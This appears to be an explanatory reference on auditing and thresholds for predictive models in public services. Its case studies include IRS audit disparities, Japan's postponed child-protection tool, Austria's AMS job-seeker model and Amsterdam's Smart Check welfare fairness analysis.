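The main remedy is a random audit, which selects claims to check at random. The checked claims then resemble the unchecked ones, even in ways that nobody recorded. If this office checked 1,000 of its 10,000 claims at random, it would expect to find about 50 wrong ones among roughly 500 from each group. It could then estimate each group's error rate at 10%, plus or minus about 2.6 percentage points. Where random audits are impossible, statistical corrections can help, but they rely on assumptions about why staff checked some claims and not others, which nobody can confirm from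 the records alone.

One drawback of random audits is that people with correct claims, about 900 in this example, would have to answer questions. The results also depend on how well the investigator carries out the audit. A child protection office cannot take children into custody at random, but it can look more closely at a random sample of the reports it was going to close.

### How the choice of outcome changed who faced a tax audit

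The US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), audits a random sample of taxpayers every year. Its examiners check these returns almost line by line, which is expensive, and only about 2% of the audited returns for 2014 were in the random sample. The sample let researchers study a question they could not answer with ordinary audit records.

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than others, and why. It uses about 148 million tax returns for 2014, the 780,000 ordinary audits of those returns, and nearly 72,000 random audits from 2010 to 2014.

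The IRS does not record race, so the researchers estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from first name, surname and neighbourhood. They then calculated the gap in audit rates in two ways:

- They weighted each return by that probability. This understates the gap if the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than other people with the same estimated probability.
- They fitted a straight line relating audits to the probability. This overstates the gap if, among people of the same race, those with a higher estimated probability face more audits.

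If both conditions hold, the true gap lies between the two results. Both held when the researchers checked them on about 2.5 million taxpayers whom they could match to voter records in North Carolina, where most voters state their race.

The overall audit rate was about 0.5%. The rate for Black taxpayers was 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points higher than for other taxpayers, or 2.9 to 4.7 times as high.

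Most of the racial gap in audit rates came from people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to workers on low and middle incomes. In the researchers' main breakdown, about 70% of the gap comes from the IRS auditing Black claimants more often than other claimants. About a fifth comes from Black taxpayers being more likely to claim the credit, because the IRS audits claimants more than four times as often as other taxpayers. Deliberate discrimination is an unlikely cause, since the selection of claimants is largely automated and does not use race.

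The researchers then used the random audits to simulate other ways of choosing claimants. Because these audits showed what an examiner would find on each return, the researchers could rank the returns by different outcomes, treat the top 1.45% as audited each time, and count who was in that group. The IRS audited the same share of claimants for 2014.

| Basis for choosing EITC claimants | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants | Average underreported tax per audited return |
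|---|---|---|---|
| What the IRS did for 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% | – |
| Predicted overclaiming of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| Actual overclaiming of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| Predicted total underreported tax | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
| Actual total underreported tax | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |

Changing the predicted outcome from overclaimed credits to total underreported tax reversed the gap. The claimants who underreport the most tax tend to omit business income and are disproportionately not Black. Because the size of a credit is capped, a model that predicts only overclaimed credits ranks these people too low. It instead favors returns with mistakes about children, such as claiming a child who does not qualify. Examiners found such errors on about 27% of Black claimants' returns and 16% of other claimants' returns. One likely reason is that people cannot claim an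 unmarried partner's child, even if they help to support that child, and marriage rates are lower among Black Americans.

The IRS keeps its selection methods confidential, so the simulation cannot prove what caused the real gap, but the evidence strongly suggests that targeting overclaimed credits did. Public documents describe the main EITC audit programme as a search for people who don't qualify for credits, and selecting returns by predicted overclaiming produces almost the same audit rates as the IRS's. Prediction also seems to contribute, because the gap is wider with predicted overclaiming than with actual overclaiming.

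The IRS had a practical reason for its choice of outcome. Auditing an EITC return with substantial business income costs about $370, compared with $23 for other EITC returns. On those averages, switching to total underreported tax would raise the cost of an audit by about $310 and the tax found by about $4,200. That would be worthwhile if the agency could expand its budget, but with a fixed budget it could carry out only about a tenth as many of these audits and would probably find less tax in total. The choice of outcome was therefore partly a budget decision, so a technical team should not make it alone.

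After the first version of the study appeared in 2023, IRS head Daniel Werfel told the Senate that the agency's own early findings supported it. He later announced that the IRS would substantially reduce audits by letter that focus on the EITC and similar credits, starting in the 2024 fiscal year. This means fewer people will be audited, but if the model is still used to find overclaimed credits, Black claimants could remain more likely to face the audits that continue.

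### Whether to predict at all

Choosing a better outcome to predict does not answer every objection. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan argue that some decisions about people should not rest on individual predictions. For example, predicting who will fail does not show what would help them. Many social outcomes are also hard to predict for any one person, and people struggle to contest a score. They think technical changes seldom remove these flaws, so developers should have to justify each use.

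The common reply is that an office without a model must still decide whom to check, and will rely on staff who may be just as biased and whose reasoning is harder to examine. Evidence from Japan offers some support for this. *児童虐待評価AIをめぐる報道を振り返っておく* (Kishimoto and Kudo, 2025), a review of press coverage of child abuse AI, cites a 2020 survey of child consultation centres. Nearly all of the centres used a risk assessment form, but only about one in ten of those that did took steps to limit differences in how staff filled it in. The US tax study also supports the reply, because the researchers could rerun a selection with a different target, which nobody can do with an inspector's intuition.

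The reply works best where an office has to choose, as when it can carry out only a limited number of audits. It is weaker where the office could instead select by lottery, apply one published rule to everybody, or simplify the rules that cause the errors. Many observers blame the EITC's high rate of improper payments on its complicated eligibility rules.

The reply also assumes that the model does at least as well as the staff. An office can and should test this before a score affects anyone.

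### Five tests, from old files to live cases

The easiest test runs the model on past cases that the developers did not use for training. It can cover thousands of cases in an afternoon and show whether the model has memorised its training data. It cannot reveal a bad label, because the test cases use the same label. Developers should also confirm that each fact in the data was on file when the decision was made. A field such as "repayment plan agreed" will make a model look very accurate in testing, but it is empty for every new claim.

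A stricter test uses cases from a later period than the training data. For example, developers might train the model on claims up to the end of 2023 and test it on claims from 2024. Rules, rents and staff habits change over time, and a random split hides the effect of these changes by mixing the years together. But outcomes arrive slowly. Elzayn and colleagues had to use 2014 as their main year because it was the latest with nearly complete audit results. Testing on a later period also can't show how the model will perform after changes that have not happened yet.

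To test the labels themselves, the office can ask experts to re-examine past cases, with no consequences for anyone. The experts should see the file as it stood at the time, but not the score, the original decision or what happened afterwards. At least two experts should judge each case independently, so that the office can measure how often they agree. If a model agrees with an expert in 65% of cases, it performs nearly as well as another expert would when experts agree with one another in 70% of cases, but poorly when they agree in 95%. Paper reviews also have limits, because an expert can't ask the claimant questions and may decide differently when nothing is at stake.

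In a silent run, the model scores new cases as they arrive while staff work as usual without seeing the scores. This shows the office what data are missing, how many flags to expect, and whether current cases resemble past ones. Cases that only the model would have picked still have no known outcome, so the office also has to check some of those.

Suppose staff can review 1,000 cases a month. The model's top 1,000 and the staff's own 1,000 share 300 cases, so each list has 700 that the other lacks. Ordinary reviews find that 140 of the staff's 700, or 20%, are wrong. The office then reviews a random 200 of the model's 700 and finds 60 wrong, or 30%. The share of wrong cases is 10 percentage points higher among the model's 700, with a margin of error of about 7 points. The reviewers should not know which list a case came from.

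Only a live pilot can show what staff do with the flags and what happens to the people concerned. The office should keep the pilot small, assign cases to the new process at random, and agree beforehand on what would end it. Amsterdam dropped a welfare model after a live pilot. A pilot can mislead if its cases are unusual. The UK's housing benefit tool was right far less often in live use than in its pilot. A short pilot will also miss harms that are rare or slow to appear. Legal duties apply from the first day because the pilot affects real people.

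In all five tests, the office should compare the model with its current practice, using the same number of reviews for both. A model with 13% precision is an improvement if staff find errors in 8% of the cases they choose themselves, but even 60% precision is too low if staff already reach 65%. Offices often lack these figures for their own staff, and collecting them is worthwhile even if the model is never used.

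### Japan's national child protection tool

Japan put its tool through a test of this kind before release, and the results stopped the project.

Ministers had called for an AI tool in March 2019, after several children died from abuse. Development began in 2021 and cost about 1 billion yen (roughly $7 million), according to press reports that Kishimoto and Kudo reviewed. The developers trained the model on about 5,000 abuse records. Staff had to enter 91 pieces of information about a case, such as whether the child had injuries and how the parents behaved. The tool then returned a custody score and a recurrence score between 0 and 100. The prototype was nearly complete by March 2024.

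*児童相談所業務におけるデジタル技術の利活用の在り方に関する調査研究事業* (Nomura Research Institute, 2025), a report on digital technology in child consultation centres, describes the test. In September and October 2024, centres in ten local authorities supplied 100 past cases, which they chose by considering the type of abuse, the child's home and whether officials had taken the child into custody. Staff re-enacted the emergency meeting at which they would normally decide. One presented the case, and the group agreed on each entry using what they had known at the time. Senior staff then judged whether the tool's scores were reasonable.

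| Verdict of senior staff | Custody score | Recurrence score |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | 37 | 49 |
| Too low | 41 | 36 |
| Too high | 13 | 7 |
| Range too wide to be useful | 8 | 3 |
| Could not judge | 1 | 5 |

Staff had doubts about 63 of the 100 custody scores. Sakamaki (2025), in *Japan postpones deploying AI tool to detect child abuse amid high error rates*, reported that the tool was incorrect in about 60% of cases. That slightly overstates the result, because the 63 include nine scores that staff found too vague or could not assess. The test measured disagreement between the tool and senior staff and did not establish which children were really in danger.

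With 100 cases, the margin of error for the 63% is:

1.96 × √(0.63 × 0.37 / 100) ≈ 0.095

If the cases were a random sample, the true figure would lie between about 54% and 72%. But the centres picked the cases, so the rate in everyday work could fall outside that range. Even so, it is hard to defend a tool when senior staff doubt its custody score in more than half of a varied set of cases.

The reviewers also saw the score before they judged it, which may have drawn some of them towards it and made the tool look better. They knew the cases too, and anyone who remembers that a child was later hurt will tend to judge that child's score too low. Nobody measured how often two senior officials would have disagreed about the same child, so there is no human figure to compare with the 63%.

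The staff's explanations are more convincing than the percentage. The tool mostly recorded whether something was present, not how bad it was, so a light scratch counted as the same entry as a set of old and new bruises. It had no entry for some facts, such as whether the child feared a parent or could safely stay with a grandparent. Nomura Research Institute concluded that more training data or a better algorithm would not make the tool accurate enough, because the model never received the information. According to Kishimoto and Kudo, experts thought that adding more questions would take staff too long.

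The tool could be released nationally only if both scores were reasonably accurate, no high-risk case received a low score, and staff could use it in the time available. It came close to meeting only the third condition. No test of this size could confirm the second, because even if the tool had scored 100 high-risk cases without missing any, its true miss rate could still have been as high as 3%. That condition was also stricter than the standard for officials, who miss some cases too and aren't required to catch every one.

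There was good reason to be strict, however, even though the tool was only meant to support officials, who would make the final decision. Nomura Research Institute argued that the score still had to be accurate on its own, because centres across the country would use it in different ways. Staff at the centres feared that a low score would give inexperienced colleagues a false first impression of a case. The agency in charge did not accept that human review could make up for a weak model, a sounder position than many offices take.

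The Children and Families Agency, which had taken over the project from the health ministry, announced the postponement in December 2024. Press reports made it widely known the following March. The agency plans to develop a version that learns from written case notes instead of fixed entries. In the meantime it has turned to software that transcribes and summarises interviews, because paperwork takes up more staff time than any other task. In January 2026 the agency's *Notice of Procurement (Goods & Services)* (2026) invited bids for work that included putting national AI tools for the centres on the government's cloud system.

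Kishimoto and Kudo conclude that an agency should decide before development starts which results would make it stop, because officials find it hard to stop a project once they have committed money and their reputations to it. Japan held its decisive test after the prototype was almost finished. In the first year, before anyone trained a model, staff could have filled in the form for 100 old cases, which would have revealed many of the missing entries.

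## Setting the threshold

Once a model has passed its tests, the office still has to set the threshold, the score at which a case goes to a reviewer. With a lower threshold, the office finds more wrong claims but also troubles more people whose claims are correct. Someone has to decide how many correct claims are worth checking to find one wrong one, because no statistical test can settle that.

### Capacity, costs or a fixed rule

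The simplest way to set a threshold is by staff capacity. If reviewers can handle 500 cases a week, the office ranks the week's cases by score and sends them the top 500. The threshold is then the 500th case's score. The simulation of US tax audits used this approach, selecting the top 1.45% of returns under each method. Every flagged case gets a review, no backlog builds up, and the scores only need to be in the right order. The drawback is that the threshold moves with the workload. A claim that staff would check in a quiet week may be approved without review in a busy one, and in a very quiet week staff will use their spare time to question people who are almost certainly honest.

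An office can instead flag a case when a review is likely to do more good than harm. This rule treats cases with the same risk the same way every week, and it requires the office to write down how it thinks a wrong flag affects a person. The office needs calibrated scores and must assign values to benefits and harms that have no market price.

A ministry, a board or a parliament can also fix the threshold in a published rule. Every local office then applies the same rule, and people can debate it before it affects them. But a fixed threshold doesn't adjust as the economy and the model change, and a round figure may have little justification.

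A cost rule and a capacity limit work well together. The cost rule gives the lowest score worth reviewing, and capacity determines how far down the list staff get. Staff should stop at that score even if they have time to review more cases. If they never reach it, the office has evidence that it needs more reviewers.

The person who signs off on a threshold should be able to answer for its consequences. A head of operations can sign off on one based on review capacity, provided the document also estimates how many wrong claims will go unchecked. Analysts can calculate what a review costs and saves, but the head of the agency or the minister should decide how much weight to give to harming an innocent person. The body that makes a fixed rule should sign it and record its reasons.

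Official documents leave much about setting thresholds open. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, analysed 37 UK and EU documents on checking AI in public services. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to test them against measures and thresholds defined in advance, but lets providers choose the levels. UK guidance mentions that senior staff or an ethics board could give approval for high-risk uses.

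### The cost rule

Let *p* be the probability that a claim is wrong. A review prevents a loss *B* if the claim is wrong, costs the office *C* either way, and does harm *H* to the claimant if the claim is correct. On average, a review therefore brings:

p × B − C − (1 − p) × H

The office should flag the claim when this is greater than zero. Collecting the terms with *p* on one side gives:

p × (B + H) > C + H

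p > (C + H) / (B + H)

Suppose a review costs €40, prevents a €600 loss if the claim is wrong, and does €60 of harm to the claimant if it is correct. A review is then worthwhile when the probability that the claim is wrong is above (40 + 60) / (600 + 60), or about 15%. If the office counts only its own money, the threshold drops to 40 / 600, or about 7%, and it also flags people whose probability of a wrong claim is between 7% and 15%.

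The formula assumes that reviewers catch every wrong claim they look at. If they catch four in five, the average loss prevented falls to €480 and the threshold rises to about 19%. The formula also assumes that all errors are about the same size. With the same review cost and harm, a possible €20,000 error is worth checking when its probability is 0.5%, but a possible €100 error is worth checking only when its probability is above 62.5%. When amounts vary this much, the office should set a separate threshold for each size of claim.

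### Putting a price on a wrong flag

The office can find *B* and *C* in its accounts, but not *H*. Some of the harm is easy to count, such as the hours a claimant spends finding documents or the interest on a loan taken out while waiting. Fear of an investigation and an eligible person's decision never to claim again are harder to value in money. An average also understates the harm of a delay to people who have no money to live on while they wait. In child protection, there is no common unit for comparing an unjustified investigation of a family with an injury that nobody prevented.

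The threshold is sensitive to this uncertain number:

| Harm of a wrong flag (H) | Threshold |
|---|---|
| €0 | 7% |
| €20 | 10% |
| €60 | 15% |
| €200 | 30% |
| €600 | 53% |

Leaving *H* out because it is uncertain amounts to setting it at zero, which is almost certainly wrong. An office that cannot agree on a figure can work backwards from the threshold *t* it proposes to use:

H = (t × B − C) / (1 − t)

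In this example, a threshold of 10% implies that a wrong flag does about €22 of harm. A senior official who could not have estimated that harm can probably still judge whether €22 is a high enough estimate when an honest claimant has to wait for a first payment.

The office can also reduce the harm. If faster reviews and clearer letters cut it from €60 to €20, the threshold falls from 15% to 10%, and the office can justify checking more claims.

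### What a stricter threshold gains and misses

The invented office from the start of this reference receives 100,000 claims, of which 2,000 are wrong. Suppose it raises its threshold, so that the model flags 30% of the wrong claims and 1.5% of the correct ones.

| | Original threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 60% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 8% | 1.5% |
| Claims flagged | 9,040 | 2,070 |
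| Rightly flagged | 1,200 | 600 |
| Wrongly flagged | 7,840 | 1,470 |
| Wrong claims missed | 800 | 1,400 |
| Precision | 13% | 29% |

Precision more than doubles, though 71% of the flags are still wrong. The change spares 6,370 people with correct claims from having to answer questions, but the office misses another 600 wrong claims, which at €600 each cost it €360,000.

To decide between the two thresholds, the office should look at the 6,970 claims that only the original threshold flags. Of these, 600 (8.6%) are wrong. That is more than the 7% needed if the office ignores harm to claimants, but less than the 15% needed if it counts €60 of harm for each flag on a correct claim. The 13% precision is misleading here because it includes the riskiest claims, which both thresholds flag.

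In money alone, the original threshold gains the office €358,400 and the stricter one gains it €277,200. When the harm done by wrong flags is included, the original threshold has a net loss of €112,000, while the stricter one has a net gain of €189,000. The stricter threshold is better whenever a wrong flag does more than about €13 of harm.

### Correcting for a different base rate

A threshold of 15% makes sense only if a score of 0.15 means a 15% chance that the claim is wrong. Often it does not, because the training data contained a different share of wrong claims than the claims being scored. When only 2% of claims are wrong, a model has few errors to learn from, so developers frequently train it on equal numbers of wrong and correct claims. Its scores then reflect an error rate of 50% rather than 2%.

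The odds formula used earlier provides a correction. Only the odds that any claim is wrong, known as the prior odds, differ between training and real use, so the office replaces the training figure with the real one:

corrected odds = odds from the score × (real prior odds / training prior odds)

A score of 0.7 means the odds that a claim is wrong are 0.7 / 0.3, or 2.33. Half the training claims were wrong, so the training prior odds are 1. Only 2% of real claims are wrong, so the real prior odds are 2 / 98, or about 0.02. Multiplying 2.33 by the ratio of the real prior odds to the training prior odds gives corrected odds of about 0.048, a probability of 4.5%, so the claim is probably fine.

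If this office flagged every claim with an uncorrected score of 0.15 or more, it would check claims whose real chance of being wrong was as low as 0.4%. To flag only claims with a real chance of 15% or more, it would have to set the threshold on the uncorrected scores at about 0.90. The correction does not change the order of the claims, so an office that reviews its 500 highest-scoring claims does not need it.

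The correction assumes that wrong claims look the same as they did in training and differ only in number, which does not hold when a new type of fraud appears. It also requires the true base rate, which the office has to estimate from a random sample. If 20 of 1,000 randomly chosen claims are wrong, the true base rate could plausibly be between 1.1% and 2.9%, and the corrected probability for a score of 0.7 could be between about 2.6% and 6.5%.

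### Austria's three groups of job seekers

Austria's public employment service, the Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS), planned to use published cut-offs to decide how much help job seekers would get. Its model used facts such as age, gender, education, health, work history and the regional job market to predict whether a person would have at least 90 days of unsubsidised work within seven months, and whether they would have at least 180 days within two years. Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter (2018), who worked for the firm that built the model, Synthesis Forschung, described the method and reported how often the predictions were right in *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell*.

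| Group | Cut-off | Share of cases | Predictions that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| High chances | Above 66% on the seven-month outcome | 32% | 80% |
| Middle chances | Everyone else | 64% | – |
| Low chances | Below 25% on the two-year outcome | 4% | 85% |

The figures cover about 440,000 cases at the start of unemployment, all with complete records for the previous four years. By these figures, about 28,000 people in the high group did not find enough work within seven months, and about 2,600 in the low group did find enough within two years. The low group's share grew with time out of work and was 65% among people still registered after two years.

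According to AMS training slides (Marte-Huainigg, 2020, *Arbeitsmarktchancen Assistenz-System*), the agency wanted to save money on the high group and concentrate on the middle one. Advisers would see people in the middle group more often and give them most of the support. People in the low group would get counselling to stabilise their situation, and outside providers would give them intensive individual support so that AMS staff had more time for the middle group. Everyone would still get help finding vacancies.

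Several policy rules overrode the scores. AMS placed everyone under 18 in the middle group because the law requires them to be in education or training. People under 25 could not be in the low group, and adults with a firm job offer went into the high group. Disabled people and those over 50 kept their access to support whatever their score.

#### Where the cut-offs came from

There are two accounts of how AMS chose its cut-offs of 66% and 25%. Holl and colleagues described choosing a cut-off that maximises the sum of sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without the outcome whom the model classifies correctly). AMS (2019) told the digital rights group epicenter.works that more than 75% of predictions were correct in the top and bottom thirds of the scores, and that predictions became less reliable towards the middle. It had therefore set the cut-offs to place doubtful cases in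 the middle group. Allhutter, Cech and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* that a similar statement from AMS contradicted the published method.

The two methods can set very different thresholds. With calibrated scores, maximising sensitivity plus specificity always puts the threshold at the base rate. In the invented benefits office, this would flag everybody with more than a 2% chance of a wrong claim, whatever a review cost. The AMS letter's reasoning is closer to the cost rule, because the service preferred the mistake that left a person with more help. That is the better argument, although AMS did not put a figure on either mistake.

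The error rates are also less impressive than they look. If scores are calibrated, predictions for people above 66% will be right at least 66% of the time, and predictions for people below 25% at least 75% of the time. Both rates measure precision, so they don't count the cases each prediction missed. Allhutter and colleagues gave an example with two invented sets of predictions. Both had a precision of 80%, but one was correct for 88% of people overall and the other for 76%.

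AMS told epicenter.works that counting both kinds of error made no sense, because the middle group carried no prediction that could turn out wrong. But people in the middle group who then spent two years without work should have been in the low group, and the published rates do not count them. AMS also argued, correctly, that the model should be compared with advisers working alone, but it gave no figures to support its view that advisers and the model together would do best.

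As Allhutter and colleagues noted, a fixed cut-off also meant that one percentage point could decide whether a person got full support, and the published method contained no guidance for borderline cases. Advisers were supposed to deal with these by changing the person's group. In its leaflet *AMAS Arbeitsmarktchancen-Assistenzsystem* (2019), the labour ministry (BMASGK) promised that the adviser would always decide. But Marte-Huainigg's slides list exceptions for the policy rules and for cases in which a separate check of the person's prospects gave a different result from the adviser's.

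AMS also had to account for changing conditions, because the outcome its long-term score predicts takes two years to observe. The regional figures for that score in 2020 came from 2016. For the 2020 model, AMS added a correction for the economic cycle, calculated separately for each of five types of regional job market. This correction has the same purpose as the odds correction and the same weakness, which is that someone must estimate current conditions. The slides, dated 13 March 2020, have the note "Corona?" beside the unemployment forecast.

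#### The legal dispute

In August 2020 Austria's data protection authority banned the system from the start of 2021 unless AMS could show a suitable legal basis. It considered the scores automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. Only internal guidelines gave advisers the final decision, and the authority thought some might rely on the score alone. The Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban in December 2020.

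The Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2023) set that judgment aside two weeks after the SCHUFA ruling. It accepted that employment law gave AMS a sufficient basis for processing the data in general. But it held that the score could itself be a prohibited decision if it largely determined a person's group, even if advisers made the final choice and were trained to question the score. The lower court had not established how much weight the score would carry, so it had to hear the case again.

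On 1 September 2025 the lower court again ruled for AMS. According to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), the court found that advisers kept full authority and could use other information to override the model. It did not allow an ordinary appeal, although the data protection authority could still try an extraordinary one. Because the model was never launched nationwide, nobody knows how often advisers would have overridden it in everyday work.

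The AMS tool no longer exists, although Eurofound describes the ruling as supporting its continued use. In autumn 2020, AMS had to delete the data and nearly everything it had developed, losing work worth about €2.5 million, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*. AMS head Johannes Kopf said after the ruling that the service would not revive the tool.

### When a language model's settings change the flags

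The Austrian score came from a published formula. An office that uses a language model to sort documents may get less stable scores, because small changes in how staff set up the model can alter the scores.

Yorke tested this with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The model sorted 1,200 questions put to the UK prime minister into 21 topics under eight configurations, which differed in things like whether the instructions included examples or asked for reasoning first. For each configuration, a program extracted a score from the model's internal probabilities, and Yorke applied a hypothetical review rule that would send any output scoring below 0.99 to a human. Here a low score triggers the flag, because the score is supposed to show confidence in the answer.

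The eight configurations were almost equally accurate, agreeing with human coders on 68.2% to 70.3% of questions. But the share of outputs flagged for review ranged from 0.9% (about 11 questions) to 41.0% (about 490).

| Configuration | Flagged for review | Accuracy, all outputs | Accuracy, unflagged outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 36.0% | 69.6% | 83.6% |
| Reasoning before the answer | 0.9% | 68.5% | 68.7% |

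Under the default configuration, the rule picked out many of the doubtful answers. When the model reasoned first, nearly every score was close to 1, even for answers that differed from the human coding, so the rule was almost useless. This may be partly because the program read the probability at one point in the text, which could fall before the final answer when reasoning came first. The result therefore does not show that reasoning makes models overconfident. Still, an office using this rule with reasoning would have had almost nothing to review, and could have mistaken that for good performance.

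If an office set the threshold by how many cases it can review, it would fix the number of reviews, but with a poor score it could still review the wrong cases. It could instead review every question on which the configurations disagree. In Yorke's data, this would flag 24.3% of the questions, and the default configuration would be 79.0% accurate on the rest. It would miss 191 questions on which all eight configurations gave the same answer but the human coders gave a different one.

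The experiment covered only one model and one task, and no actual reviewers took part. Even so, the gap between 0.9% and 41.0% is large enough that an office should treat a threshold as valid only for the exact model, instructions and scoring method it tested. After any change, the office should again measure the flag rate and the accuracy of unflagged outputs.

### Whether to publish the threshold

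Agencies that look for fraud often fear that people will use a published threshold to avoid detection. This is a real risk with simple rules. If an office checks every deduction above €5,000, some people will claim €4,999. The office can look for this in its own data, because such claims form an unusual cluster just below the limit.

The threshold of a predictive model reveals much less. Knowing that an office flags claims above 0.15 does not help people who cannot calculate their own score. They would also need to know which facts the model uses, how much each one counts, and which they could falsify without another check catching them. The case for secrecy is therefore stronger for the weights than for the threshold. An office that sets its threshold by capacity has no fixed number to reveal. Random checks may also send even a perfectly disguised claim to a reviewer.

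Governments differ in how much they disclose about their thresholds. Amsterdam's welfare model had a known threshold of 0.56, while the UK benefits department withholds the threshold for its advances model. Austria published its cut-offs and the weights of one of its 96 models. Job seekers could do little to exploit this information, because most of the inputs, such as age and past employment, are difficult or impossible to change. Outsiders could use it to question the error rates and notice the conflicting explanations. Austria did not publish the full variables and weights of the other models. When epicenter.works asked for them, the employment service, AMS, answered that documenting them would cost about €4,500.

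An agency with good evidence of gaming can withhold the exact threshold from the public but show it to auditors, regulators and courts. It should still publish who approved the threshold, how they chose it and how much harm they assumed a wrong flag would do. Anyone who also knows the review cost and the prevented loss could work out the threshold from the assumed harm, but that figure would be of little use to a fraudster, and people who may be wrongly flagged have a strong interest in knowing it.

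## Checking for unequal errors between groups: Amsterdam's welfare model

A well-chosen threshold can still leave one group with most of the wrong flags. To check for this, an office calculates the error measures separately for each group and compares them. Amsterdam did this before and during the live pilot of Smart Check, a model meant to pick out welfare applications worth investigating. The city abandoned the project after the pilot, in 2023.

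### What Smart Check was meant to do

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators, who may ask for bank records, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced. The city finds nothing wrong in more than half of these investigations, according to a city policy adviser's figures reported in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

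Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and reject a larger share of those it investigated. It also wanted the model to avoid bias against vulnerable groups and outperform city staff. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people facing debt collection.

The model used 15 facts about each applicant. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, groups them under address, housing, income, assets and earlier benefits. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid facts such as postcode that can stand in for ethnicity. It chose a type of model whose scores staff can trace back to the individual facts. Applications that scored above 0.56 went for further investigation.

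The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports found two weaknesses in these data (*Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*). The first was that the label "worth investigating" recorded a judgement, and the city admitted that staff could interpret it subjectively. The second weakness was that more than half of the training cases had this label, while staff flagged only about 7% of people in everyday work.

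The city consulted its Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates. The council persuaded the city to use fewer facts in the model and to drop age, but in March 2022 it called for the experiment to end. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so scoring all of them was disproportionate.

### Four ways to compare two groups

Lighthouse Reports published four measures of the first model's performance for applicants with and without Dutch nationality. For every 1,000 applicants in each group, its percentages imply these counts:

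| | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Worth investigating, flagged | 354 | 209 |
| Worth investigating, not flagged | 243 | 261 |
| Not worth investigating, flagged | 177 | 137 |
| Not worth investigating, not flagged | 226 | 393 |

Each measure divides one part of this table by another:

| Measure | Calculation | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | All flagged / everyone | 53.04% | 34.58% |
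| Wrong among flagged | Wrongly flagged / all flagged | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| False positive share | Wrongly flagged / everyone | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged / everyone not worth investigating | 43.88% | 25.86% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on three of the four measures. Among applicants with nothing to investigate, the model flagged 44% of those who were non-Dutch and 26% of those who were Dutch. The model was biased against Dutch applicants on the remaining measure, "wrong among flagged" (100% minus precision), because flags on them were more likely to be mistakes.

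Privacy law prevented the city from handing over individual records, so Lighthouse Reports sent its tests to city staff, who ran them and returned totals. The city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results, and some of its figures for the later version of the model differ slightly from those in its bias report.

### Why the measures cannot all be equal

The false positive share depends on how many people in a group have nothing to investigate, and on how often the model flags those people:

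false positive share = false positive rate × (1 − base rate)

Rearranging this gives the base rate that the published figures imply:

base rate = 1 − (false positive share / false positive rate)

This is about 60% for non-Dutch applicants (1 − 17.68 / 43.88) and about 47% for Dutch applicants (1 − 13.70 / 25.86). Both are far above 7%, so the four measures describe unusually suspicious cases rather than the ordinary flow of applications.

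The formula implies that groups with different base rates can have the same false positive share and the same false positive rate only if the model never flags anyone wrongly. A model could match such groups on share flagged, wrong among flagged and false positive share, but people with nothing to investigate would then face a higher false positive rate in the group with the higher base rate.

A better-known impossibility result concerns sensitivity, false positive rate and precision. Suppose two groups have different base rates, both above 0% and below 100%. If a model has the same nonzero sensitivity and the same nonzero false positive rate in both groups, its precision must differ between them. This follows from the odds formula given earlier. When both rates are equal across the groups, the formula multiplies each group's odds by the same number, so the odds remain different.

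The result also applies to selection by caseworkers or by lottery. If Amsterdam had picked applicants from this set at random, everyone would have had the same chance of being flagged, but 40% of the flags on non-Dutch applicants and 53% of those on Dutch applicants would have been wrong. A gap on one measure therefore doesn't prove that the selection was unfair.

Full equality on every measure is impossible when base rates differ, but a better model can still shrink some gaps without widening others. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the result when it writes that reducing bias on one definition always increases it on another. The first model flagged about 59% of the non-Dutch applications that were worth investigating but only 44% of the Dutch ones. If better data had raised the Dutch figure to 59% without adding wrong flags, the share of wrong flags among flagged Dutch applicants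 would have dropped from 39.6% to about 33%, the same as for non-Dutch applicants. The gap in the share of applicants flagged would also have narrowed, and the gap in false positive rates would not have changed.

This analysis assumes that the labels are correct. The 60% and 47% are shares of cases that staff judged worth investigating. If staff were quicker to find fault with non-Dutch applicants, their bias explains part of the difference in base rates, and some of the flags counted as correct for non-Dutch applicants were wrong.

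### Why the city chose the false positive share

Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share between groups because it wanted to spread the harm of unjustified investigations evenly. It decided against equalising the share of flagged people who were wrongly flagged, because it thought that measure was mainly about the model's efficiency.

The false positive share is also easier to calculate, because an office needs to know the outcome only for the people it flagged, whom it will have investigated anyway. The false positive rate requires the number of people with nothing to investigate, most of whom nobody checked. *The Fairness Handbook* (City of Amsterdam, 2022), by the city's data team, similarly recommends the false positive share where information about the other outcomes is insufficient.

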